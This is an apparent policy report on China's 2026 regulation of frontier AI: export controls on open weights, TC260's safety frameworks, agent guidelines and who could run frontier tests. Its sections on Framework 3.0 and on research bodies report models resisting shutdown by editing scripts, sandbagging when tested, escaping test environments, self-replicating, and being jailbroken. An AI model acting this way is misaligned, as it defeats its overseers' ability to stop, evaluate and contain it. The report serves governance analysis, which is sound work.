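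OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably make cyberattacks much worse. Brockman was criticising a competitor, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites an American and British evaluation of Kimi K3, another open Chinese model, as a sign that the alarm may be exaggerated. Still, Z.ai evidently took the risk seriously enough to hold back its product.

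Two weeks is very little time for thousands of hospitals and small companies to install fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, whereas Z.ai chose a restriction that ended with the release.

#### Less cyber data for Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot instead removed cyber-related material from the training data of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the environments in which the model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November.

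Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. In a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent and the other version scored 90.5 percent, so the precautions doubled the failure rate. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

Removing hacking material from a model's training data should be a more lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse, because someone who downloads the model can't restore a missing skill just by getting around its refusals. But a downloader with enough money and expertise could train the model on that material.

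#### Did a regulator require either step?

Both companies presented these steps as their own decisions, and accounts of the steps mention no order from a regulator. No published Chinese rule required them either. The filing tests do not cover hacking, and the relevant export rules did not exist in August and were still a draft in October.

Officials may have applied private pressure. According to Cheung and Wang, Reuters reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on their most advanced models. CNAS (2026) says the options included barring public release. So Z.ai knew about a month before its delay that the government was considering such limits.

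Moonshot's announcement came eight days after the draft export controls. Eight days is too short to plan and train such a large model, so the published draft can't explain the missing data. But the ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known what was coming.

Foreign pressure is another possible motive. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, which would threaten Chinese companies' business in the United States.

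These two cases are some evidence against Lily Ottinger's view that Chinese developers will do only what the law requires, but they don't show that the filing system reached the releases. Z.ai and Moonshot decided what to test, how much risk to accept and when to publish, and another company could choose differently.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The announcement by 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, lists 23 technologies in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine, and invites comments until 15 November. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the state media outlet Global Times, counts 14 proposed bans and 26 restrictions.

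One of the bans covers AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. Technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. In published answers, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson warned that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. The spokesperson also mentioned the danger of non-state groups obtaining them and the need to keep AI under human control. This is much closer to frontier risk than anything in the Interim Measures. The ministries also proposed banning exports of technology involving disease-causing microorganisms, in the biomedicine list.

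The controls have a commercial purpose too. 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, connects them to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it was independent again. The magazine describes the new policy as putting technological sovereignty first.

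#### Which models the controls cover

A large model's core technology would need an export licence if it met any one of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 basic calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The ministries would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. They would also restrict the export of highly capable AI agents, and ban the export of those built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

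According to 南风窗, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies through its ranking. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, so the size condition would not cover it, even though its developer considered it risky enough to delay. The controls could still cover it through its ranking or the computing power used to train it.

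#### Online access and transfer

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through an API. The ministry's question is whether the technology itself moves from China to another country. Its answers imply the following treatment for restricted models:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
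|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Installs the model on the company's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Publishes new technology as open source | Can get an automatic licence |
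| Has already made the technology public | Outside the controls |

ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, whose models people outside China were already using. The controls concern the transfer or licensing of the underlying technology, not access to a website from abroad.

This distinction protects Chinese technology fairly well, since API customers never receive the weights. It does less to prevent misuse, because someone can also plan a cyberattack through an API. A hosted service that a Chinese company sells only abroad would fall outside both model filing and the export controls.

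### A second checkpoint for open weights

Unlike the filing system, the draft creates a formal step before a company publishes a powerful model's weights. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the catalogue was still a draft. They have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

The registration form mainly asks for:

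- the exporter and the recipient
- the destination country or region
- the technology and its intended use
- the expected value of the export

These questions suit the sale of a model to a bank in Singapore, but they suit an open release much less well because anyone anywhere can obtain the model and use it for anything. Answering them also requires no evidence of what the model could do for an attacker.

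On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported the first clearances, saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to publish models as open source and license them overseas. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*).

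If the report is correct, both companies cleared the system within six days of its start. Officials could have tested the models earlier, but six days is very little time for new tests of hacking and biology capabilities. The ministry also says automatic licences will let companies export almost as soon as they report a transaction. As the system has been described so far, officials check who owns the technology, what data went into it and where it is going. The government would learn from this that a powerful model was about to become public, but not whether the model was dangerous.

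The proposed ban on malicious-code technology could make the checkpoint much stricter. If officials applied it to general-purpose models, they would have to test whether a model can write working malware, and many good coding models probably can. Most open models would pass if the ban applied only to specialised hacking tools. The favourable treatment of open-source releases suggests this narrower reading.

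*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only at certain points. For an open model, the last useful point is before the weights are uploaded. China now has a rule that applies at that point, but two ministries outside the CAC administer it. They would need either their own testers or someone else's test results.

Analysts disagree about how the government will use this power. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is not stopping open releases but is making clear that it can. Concordia AI also concluded in late October that the controls would not end open releases. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models were unlikely to stay freely downloadable.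 All three could be right, because officials could later drop the automatic licence for the strongest models.

### Why China allows open releases

China has strong reasons to keep publishing its models. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. When a company publishes a model's weights, developers around the world can improve the model and run it on their own hardware. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to the model directly, which reduces the country's dependence on Nvidia.

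Another argument for open models is security. A Chinese bank or military unit with the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. Open models also spread Chinese influence. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and the law professor Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt such models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

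Companies have their own motives for publishing models. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said that publishing a model makes a company famous and can bring in paying customers, and that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API without that openness. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models private.

In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and compares it to the spread of cheap Huawei network equipment. If that is right, Beijing has another reason to keep its review of open models light. But it could not take back weights already released, so its power over foreign users would come mainly from withholding newer versions.

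Supporters of open weights also make safety arguments. Moonshot says open weights help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models, but it doesn't show that everyone else needs the same model on the same day, and it has little to do with biological weapons.

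A senior engineer at Zhipu agrees with Kevin Xu that the cost of hardware limits the danger from open models. The engineer told Cheung and Wang that the United States, the only country able to threaten China with such models, already has stronger ones. The argument about cost is more convincing for a long hacking campaign than for biology. Someone trying to fix a failed laboratory experiment may need only a few answers, and could get them by renting enough computing power for an hour.

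Chinese experts have also told Webster that American companies, whose models are more advanced, will probably run into new dangers first. Chinese officials would then have time to stop similar releases at home. This works only if the American lead lasts and the American companies notice the danger and disclose it. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was already slightly better than the leading American models at finding known software flaws.

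Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. In May, at a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Companies would file ordinary open models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and generally not publish technology vital to national security. Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone make parts of a chemical or biological weapon or find weaknesses in computer systems.

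Huang's proposal comes closest to a frontier safety rule for open weights, but GLM-5.3 would probably fail it, and so would many other useful coding models. Officials would have to decide how much hacking ability is too much and measure it before a model is released. CNAS warns that without reliable tests, they will sometimes misjudge a model, and one they wrongly approve will spread around the world.

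## What China has added on frontier risk, and how much of it binds

Since 2024, Chinese authorities have written a great deal about AI that could help with weapons, attack networks or escape human control. Most of it is guidance, which companies can legally ignore. As of early December 2026, no published rule or standard appears to require a company to test for any of these dangers before it files a model.

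Ng describes Chinese AI policy as layered, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The national legislature passes laws, and the CAC and other agencies issue departmental rules, such as the Interim Measures. Companies must obey both. National standards can be mandatory or only recommended. Policy guidelines, in which the government tells officials and companies what it wants, rank below these, as does technical advice from bodies such as TC260.

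| Text | Kind | What it contains on frontier risk | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force January 2026) | Law | The state will improve risk monitoring and oversight | It adds no new duty |
| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | Agency rule | Expert review of highly autonomous decision-making systems | Yes, with exemptions |
| Rules on human-like services (2026) | Agency rule | Nothing directly; they cover companion chatbots | Yes |
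| Standard for AI agents (proposed 2026) | Mandatory standard | Limited permissions, human involvement, emergency shutdown | Not yet |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Policy guideline | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior | Not by themselves |
| Emergency-response guide (September 2025) | Technical advice | Hacking advice from a chatbot, as one example of an incident | No |
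| AI Safety Governance Frameworks (2024–2026) | Technical advice | Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | No |
| CAC warning (September 2026) | Official statement | Loss of control and biology | No |
| Expert drafts of an AI law | Scholars' proposals | Extreme risks | No |

The texts with the most legal force contain the least about frontier risk. The ethics review measures come closest to an exception, but they call for an expert panel rather than a test of what a model can do.

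### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. The first came out on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The second followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes it as a move from a fixed list of risks to managing AI over its whole life cycle. TC260 released the third on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week.

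Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from the CAC's own data and technology support centre, research institutes and companies. The framework is therefore good evidence of what people around the CAC worry about, but not of what the CAC's reviewers check.

| Risk | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
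|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | People use AI to find flaws, write malicious code and automate attacks | Keeps this concern | Adds AI agents that start attacks on their own, and defences that can't keep up |
| Weapons | AI makes it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction | Warns about losing control of knowledge about such weapons | Calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks |
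| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control | Describes models that have already resisted shutdown, misled testers or broken into outside systems |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the framework has covered both weapons knowledge and AI beyond human control since its first edition. Official concern about weapons has been less consistent elsewhere. AI Safety in China notes that the government's late-2025 arms control white paper discussed AI and dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses), but not biological, nuclear or cyber misuse.

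The language on loss of control has changed the most. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the first framework described it as a future possibility that could not be ruled out, in which AI might obtain outside resources, replicate, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the second, TC260 added that this might follow an unexpectedly large jump in intelligence. Xi Jinping then gave the subject top-level political backing in July 2026, when he called for AI to remain under human control.

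#### Deception, shutdown and attacks on outside systems

By the third edition, part of this scenario had moved into the present. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a section on model safety warns that a model may break rules to finish a task. It may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide what it can do, or refuse users' instructions. A separate box gives three kinds of examples from industry reports:

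- **Resisting shutdown.** Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- **Deceiving evaluators.** Some models noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better result.
- **Attacking outside systems.** Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real systems.

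The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. TC260 also warns, in its section on cybersecurity, that an agent with a legitimate goal could decide by itself to launch an attack, and that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

TC260 acknowledges that such behavior makes safety evaluations less reliable. The filing system depends on evaluations before launch, yet the test standard that companies use for filing has not changed since the framework came out.

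The framework also says that outsiders can't easily check the safety rules a company builds into a closed model, and that users can weaken or remove the safeguards in an open model, where the developer can't repair every copy. In the preface, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether they can still predict and control its development.

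TC260's warnings appear alongside more familiar political and commercial concerns. TC260 makes AI development the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. This again reflects the broad meaning of *anquan*, so the number of pages about safety is a poor guide to how much attention catastrophic risks will get.

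#### Risk grades

TC260 wants stronger safeguards for more serious risks. It proposes grading risks by where people use the system, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is.

The second dimension could matter because, under the framework, a chemistry model's ability could count towards a high grade even if its audience were too small to trigger filing.

But a grade has no legal effect on its own. If TC260 put a highly capable chemistry model in the top grade, the CAC would still need a rule that required a particular test or let officials stop the release. The framework's three-page appendix gives principles for grading, but because the framework is only guidance, it can't require the test or give officials that authority.

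#### The annex on agents

The longest of the three appendices, at nine pages, sets out a risk management framework for AI agents. In the main text, TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups. Suppose Kapok turns its homework chatbot into an agent that can log in to a school's website and hand in assignments:

| Risk | What could happen to Kapok's agent |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals its login, or the school gives it access to teachers' files |
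| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands "clear my homework" and deletes a pupil's essays |
| Use of tools | A plug-in that it relies on feeds it malicious instructions |
| Memory | Someone plants false information that it later treats as fact |

Good engineering can reduce all four. Kapok can limit the agent's access, have it ask for confirmation before deleting anything, and log what it does. These safeguards would also limit the damage from a more dangerous agent, though one very good at hacking might get around them. Kapok would still have to find out how good its agent is at hacking.

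#### Guidance with some influence

The framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told China Central Television that it is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when overseeing AI products (interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). This could give it some practical force. Kapok would find it easier to defend its agent after an accident if it had followed the framework.

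The test standard and the framework are both voluntary on paper. The filing process makes the standard binding in practice, but it does not require compliance with the framework.

The Carnegie Endowment suggested that the second framework might preview future standards and perhaps regulations. The first framework discussed weapons and loss of control in September 2024, but the national test standard that followed in April 2025 contained no tests for either. Officials have so far moved further on AI agents.

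### Rules for agents are getting closer

In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines call on developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over decisions an agent makes by itself.

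For Kapok, this could mean a working stop button, an alert when the agent tries to open a file it has no reason to use, and a way to restore deleted essays. The guidelines don't specify how often the stop button must work or what happens if it fails. To punish Kapok, officials would still have to find a violation of a law, departmental rule or mandatory standard.

TC260 has done some of the technical groundwork in a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats to AI agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most are everyday problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests at least some concern about loss of control.

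In June 2026, the state news site Xinhuanet and the think tank CAICT released a more detailed guide. Xinhuanet's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) explains that the guide sorts assistant agents into five levels of protection, from meeting basic requirements to withstanding advanced and persistent attacks. Assessors inspect documents and settings and run penetration tests, in which they try to break into the system.

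These levels measure how well an agent is protected, not how dangerous it could be. Kapok's agent could reach the highest level by resisting every attack and still be very useful for attacking a hospital. The guide also calls for ideological review of agents used in government. It recommends trusted sources of knowledge such as Xinhua's own archive, so its publisher stands to gain from the advice.

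TC260's proposed agent standard would be the important step because companies would have to meet it. Within about a year, officials have gone from a general principle about preventing loss of control to guidelines and a proposed binding standard. This supports Sheehan's view that Chinese regulators gradually turn nonbinding documents into binding ones. So far they have done this only for controls on what agents may do, not for tests of what a model can do, and nothing comparable is under way for biology.

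### A warning, a legal clause and an emergency guide

In September 2026, the CAC itself warned about both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology, according to a report in AI Safety in China on 10 September. This shows that the regulator running the filing system is aware of these risks. But the warning doesn't specify which questions Kapok should ask its chatbot, what result would be unacceptable or whom to inform.

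The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, has a similar weakness, even though a law is a much more powerful kind of text. It is in a chapter about how the state will support and promote cybersecurity. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no new obligations for developers and doesn't directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks. The article could still help the CAC politically, because officials who write a stricter rule can cite a law that directs the state to improve risk monitoring and safety oversight.

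TC260's emergency-response guide, published a week after the second framework, is more practical. It covers three kinds of incidents:

- **Content:** the system produces harmful or illegal material, including advice on hacking or stealing data.
- **Data:** someone leaks, alters or poisons data.
- **Cyberattacks:** someone tampers with the model or makes the service unavailable.

The company then grades the incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business losses and the harm to society. AI misinformation that threatens national security could fall in the top grade, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would fall in the second.

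Suppose Kapok discovers that its chatbot has been giving users working instructions for breaking into school computers. Under the guide, Kapok would grade the incident, call in its response team, suspend the service or retrain the model, and report the incident to regulators if it was significant. Afterwards it would study what went wrong and update its plans. It should also already have held drills and set up automatic alerts.

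This procedure would also be valuable in a frontier emergency, when somebody has to know whom to call and how to switch off a service. But the guide has no category for an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. If Kapok's agent copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing, there might be no illegal content, leak, attack on Kapok or business loss. Someone following the guide could reasonably give the incident a low grade or none, even though a safety researcher would be extremely worried.

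### China still has no general AI law

A general AI law could settle questions that the Interim Measures leave open, such as whether developers must test models they use internally or publish as open weights. It could also give one agency clear power to stop a dangerous release. In mid-2025, AI legislation remained on China's agenda, but its legislative plans suggested no rush to pass a general law. At a United Nations meeting in August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said China was speeding up research into broader legislation, which is a sign of interest but leaves the country at the research stage.

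Scholars have written drafts in the meantime. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan lead the two best-known teams. In 2025, they and other experts, including people at Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained China's approach in the journal *Science*. According to AI Safety in China's summary of the article, they support the exemptions for research and for publishing open models because these help innovation, but they also recognise that someone could misuse an open model to cause extreme harm. They recommend "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and want developers to provide better evidence that their safeguards work.

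One of the expert drafts was updated in 2025. In early 2026, leading legal scholars emphasized extreme risks in their proposals for a comprehensive law, and further drafts appeared that October. These drafts matter because some of their writers advise the government. But they have no legal force, and the legislature may pass a quite different law or keep adding short AI clauses to existing ones.

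The people involved also have competing aims. The *Science* article argues for simpler and more consistent rules, which companies would welcome even if they did little for frontier safety. A general law could therefore make filing easier for most services while adding strict duties for a few powerful models, or it could just make filing easier.

### Filing has already grown to cover new kinds of services

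The Cyberspace Administration of China has extended the filing system without waiting for a general law. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026, it singled out three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human interaction. These four are only 3 percent of the total, but they show that filing now covers more than chatbots on a company's servers.

#### Models on phones

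When a pupil uses Kapok's ordinary chatbot, her question goes to Kapok's servers. Kapok can check it for forbidden words and suspend her account if necessary. If the model runs on her phone, it may answer without an internet connection, so some of these safeguards have to work on the phone.

The CAC has therefore begun to review services whose models are partly outside their developers' control. This is a modest precedent for open-weight models. But a phone maker can usually fix or remove a faulty model with a software update, while the developer of an open-weight model can't do this for every copy. Models small enough to run on a phone are also much weaker than the ones that cause most of the concern about frontier risk.

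#### Companion chatbots

Human-like services, which are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or other companion, are a better test of whether the CAC can extend its rules to a new kind of harm. AI Safety in China reports that the new rules ban AI partners for minors but encourage companion services in principle if they meet certain requirements. Once a companion service has a million registered users, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial internet office.

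Suppose Kapok gives its homework chatbot a personality and a memory so pupils can talk to it about their worries. Kapok is not allowed to turn it into a virtual girlfriend for a 15-year-old. As the service grows, officials may also look at whether it makes lonely pupils dependent on it, which could happen even if the chatbot never mentions politics.

The CAC dealt with this harm through a departmental rule, and the November notice now mentions human-like services separately. TC260 has proposed a mandatory standard for companions as well. The agency could follow the same steps for frontier risk:

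| Step | Companion chatbots | What frontier risk would need |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | Unhealthy attachment, especially among minors | For example, substantial help with a biological weapon |
| Decide who needs an extra assessment | Services with a million registered users | Models above a certain level of capability |
| Write a test | Conversations that could reveal manipulation or dependence | Long tasks in a secure test environment, without the model's refusals |
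| Act on the result | Change the chatbot or restrict its users | Delay the release, limit access or keep the weights private |

This is good evidence that filing can grow beyond political censorship, and Sheehan's supporters are right to cite it, but it is weaker evidence that the system can measure dangerous capabilities. Officials can spot many problems with an AI companion by chatting with it, and parents complain when their children become attached to one. Officials would have neither advantage in checking whether a model can help design pathogens. The million-user threshold would also make little sense for biological risks, where one user could be enough to cause serious harm.

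The companion rules also cost the industry relatively little. Kapok can stop offering virtual girlfriends to teenagers and still sell its best model. A frontier rule might force a leading developer to hold back its most valuable product, and the CAC's success with companions doesn't show that it would prevail if the developer objected.

### The search for a required frontier test

The CAC does not appear to have added a frontier test to filing. The test standard, where one would most likely appear, contains none. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026 mentions no extra examination for highly capable models. It refers only to the Interim Measures and describes the usual choice between filing and registration.

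Some existing requirements come close:

| Requirement | Why it falls short of a frontier test |
|---|---|
| Companies must look for backdoors in their models | A model with no backdoor can still be very good at hacking |
| Experts must review highly autonomous decision-making systems | A review need not measure capabilities, and an approved project may be exempt |
| Officials made MiniMax add safeguards against malicious code | This was an order to one company during a campaign, and concerned what the model would agree to write |

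Officials could be running such tests in secret, since they don't publish the questions they ask during filing. They might have good reasons, as a public list of biology questions could help companies cheat and help people build weapons. But the tests would be hard to hide completely, because companies would need time, money and specialists to prepare, and the lawyers who guide them through filing would probably hear about it.

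A technical official at the CAC also describes gaps in more basic testing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the agency's data and technology support centre, says China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. If the regulator still lacks routine tests of guardrails, it is unlikely to have a mature secret programme for testing models for biological weapons risks.

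### Who could run frontier tests

Asia Society found in 2026 that Beijing still had no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks. It says the people who know how to test models are usually not the officials who can stop a release. At least nine Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies have some interest in the problem.

#### The CAC and its technical bodies

The CAC has the clearest power over public services, so it could use test results immediately. It also has its own technical organisations. Its data and technology support centre helped write Framework 3.0. The national computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC, released the second framework with TC260 and routinely deals with cyberattacks.

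The emergency response centre looks like the most natural choice for hacking tests. Its staff presumably know how real attackers behave, and the CAC wouldn't have to negotiate with another ministry. But no published mandate makes the centre responsible for testing models before filing, and its cybersecurity experts would be little help with biological viruses.

Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told state television that evaluation should combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This could reduce the CAC's workload, because it would need only enough experts to recheck some of the results. However, regulators would need a standard for adequate testing before their spot checks could catch poor tests.

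#### CAICT

CAICT already tests models for hacking and has added deception and loss of control to its benchmark. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, it acknowledges that safety testing is becoming harder and that older management methods fit AI badly.

CAICT may not treat every frontier risk as urgent. In late 2025 it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought such an event unlikely in the near term. The escapes from test environments in 2026 may have changed its mind. CAICT also answers to the industry ministry, not the CAC, so a bad result from its laboratory doesn't automatically block a filing.

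#### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest public record of research on loss of control. In a 2025 study described by AI Safety in China, its researchers tested whether 21 language models would copy themselves without permission. In one scenario, demand rose suddenly and an agent might create a copy to cope. In another, the agent's computing resources were shrinking, and a copy might help it keep running.

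The researchers divided the process into four steps: the model had to recognise that something needed to be done, decide to copy itself, make a working copy and check that the copy had achieved its aim. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The researchers designed both situations to tempt the models, so the result doesn't mean that they would escape from a real company. But it shows that a Chinese laboratory can build the kind of test that the filing process lacks.

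The laboratory has no power to approve or refuse models. It also develops its own models, so other companies might object if it examined theirs. The CAC could avoid that objection by having someone else run the laboratory's tests.

Universities have relevant skills in biology. Researchers from Peking University and several Chinese and American partners tested models that design proteins, using 429 known toxins and viral proteins. Their attacks got past safeguards up to 70 percent of the time. Filing would probably miss such models even if tests for chatbots improved, because a tool that outputs protein sequences for scientists has almost no power to influence public opinion.

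#### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Leading Chinese institutions launched the association around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (AI Safety in China, 2025) and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. An article in AI Frontiers suggested it could become the core of something important, but questioned whether it was mostly talk. It has no authority over filing and does little testing of its own.

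#### Connecting the experts to the filing process

China could solve much of this problem without creating a new institute. TC260's working group on AI safety, set up in early 2026, could write the tests. The Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and biology experts could help design them, and an approved body could run them on the most capable models. The CAC would then need to make a satisfactory result a condition of filing.

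Chinese plans for technical standards already included frontier risks in early 2025. Nearly two years later, companies still file their models without a test for any of these risks.
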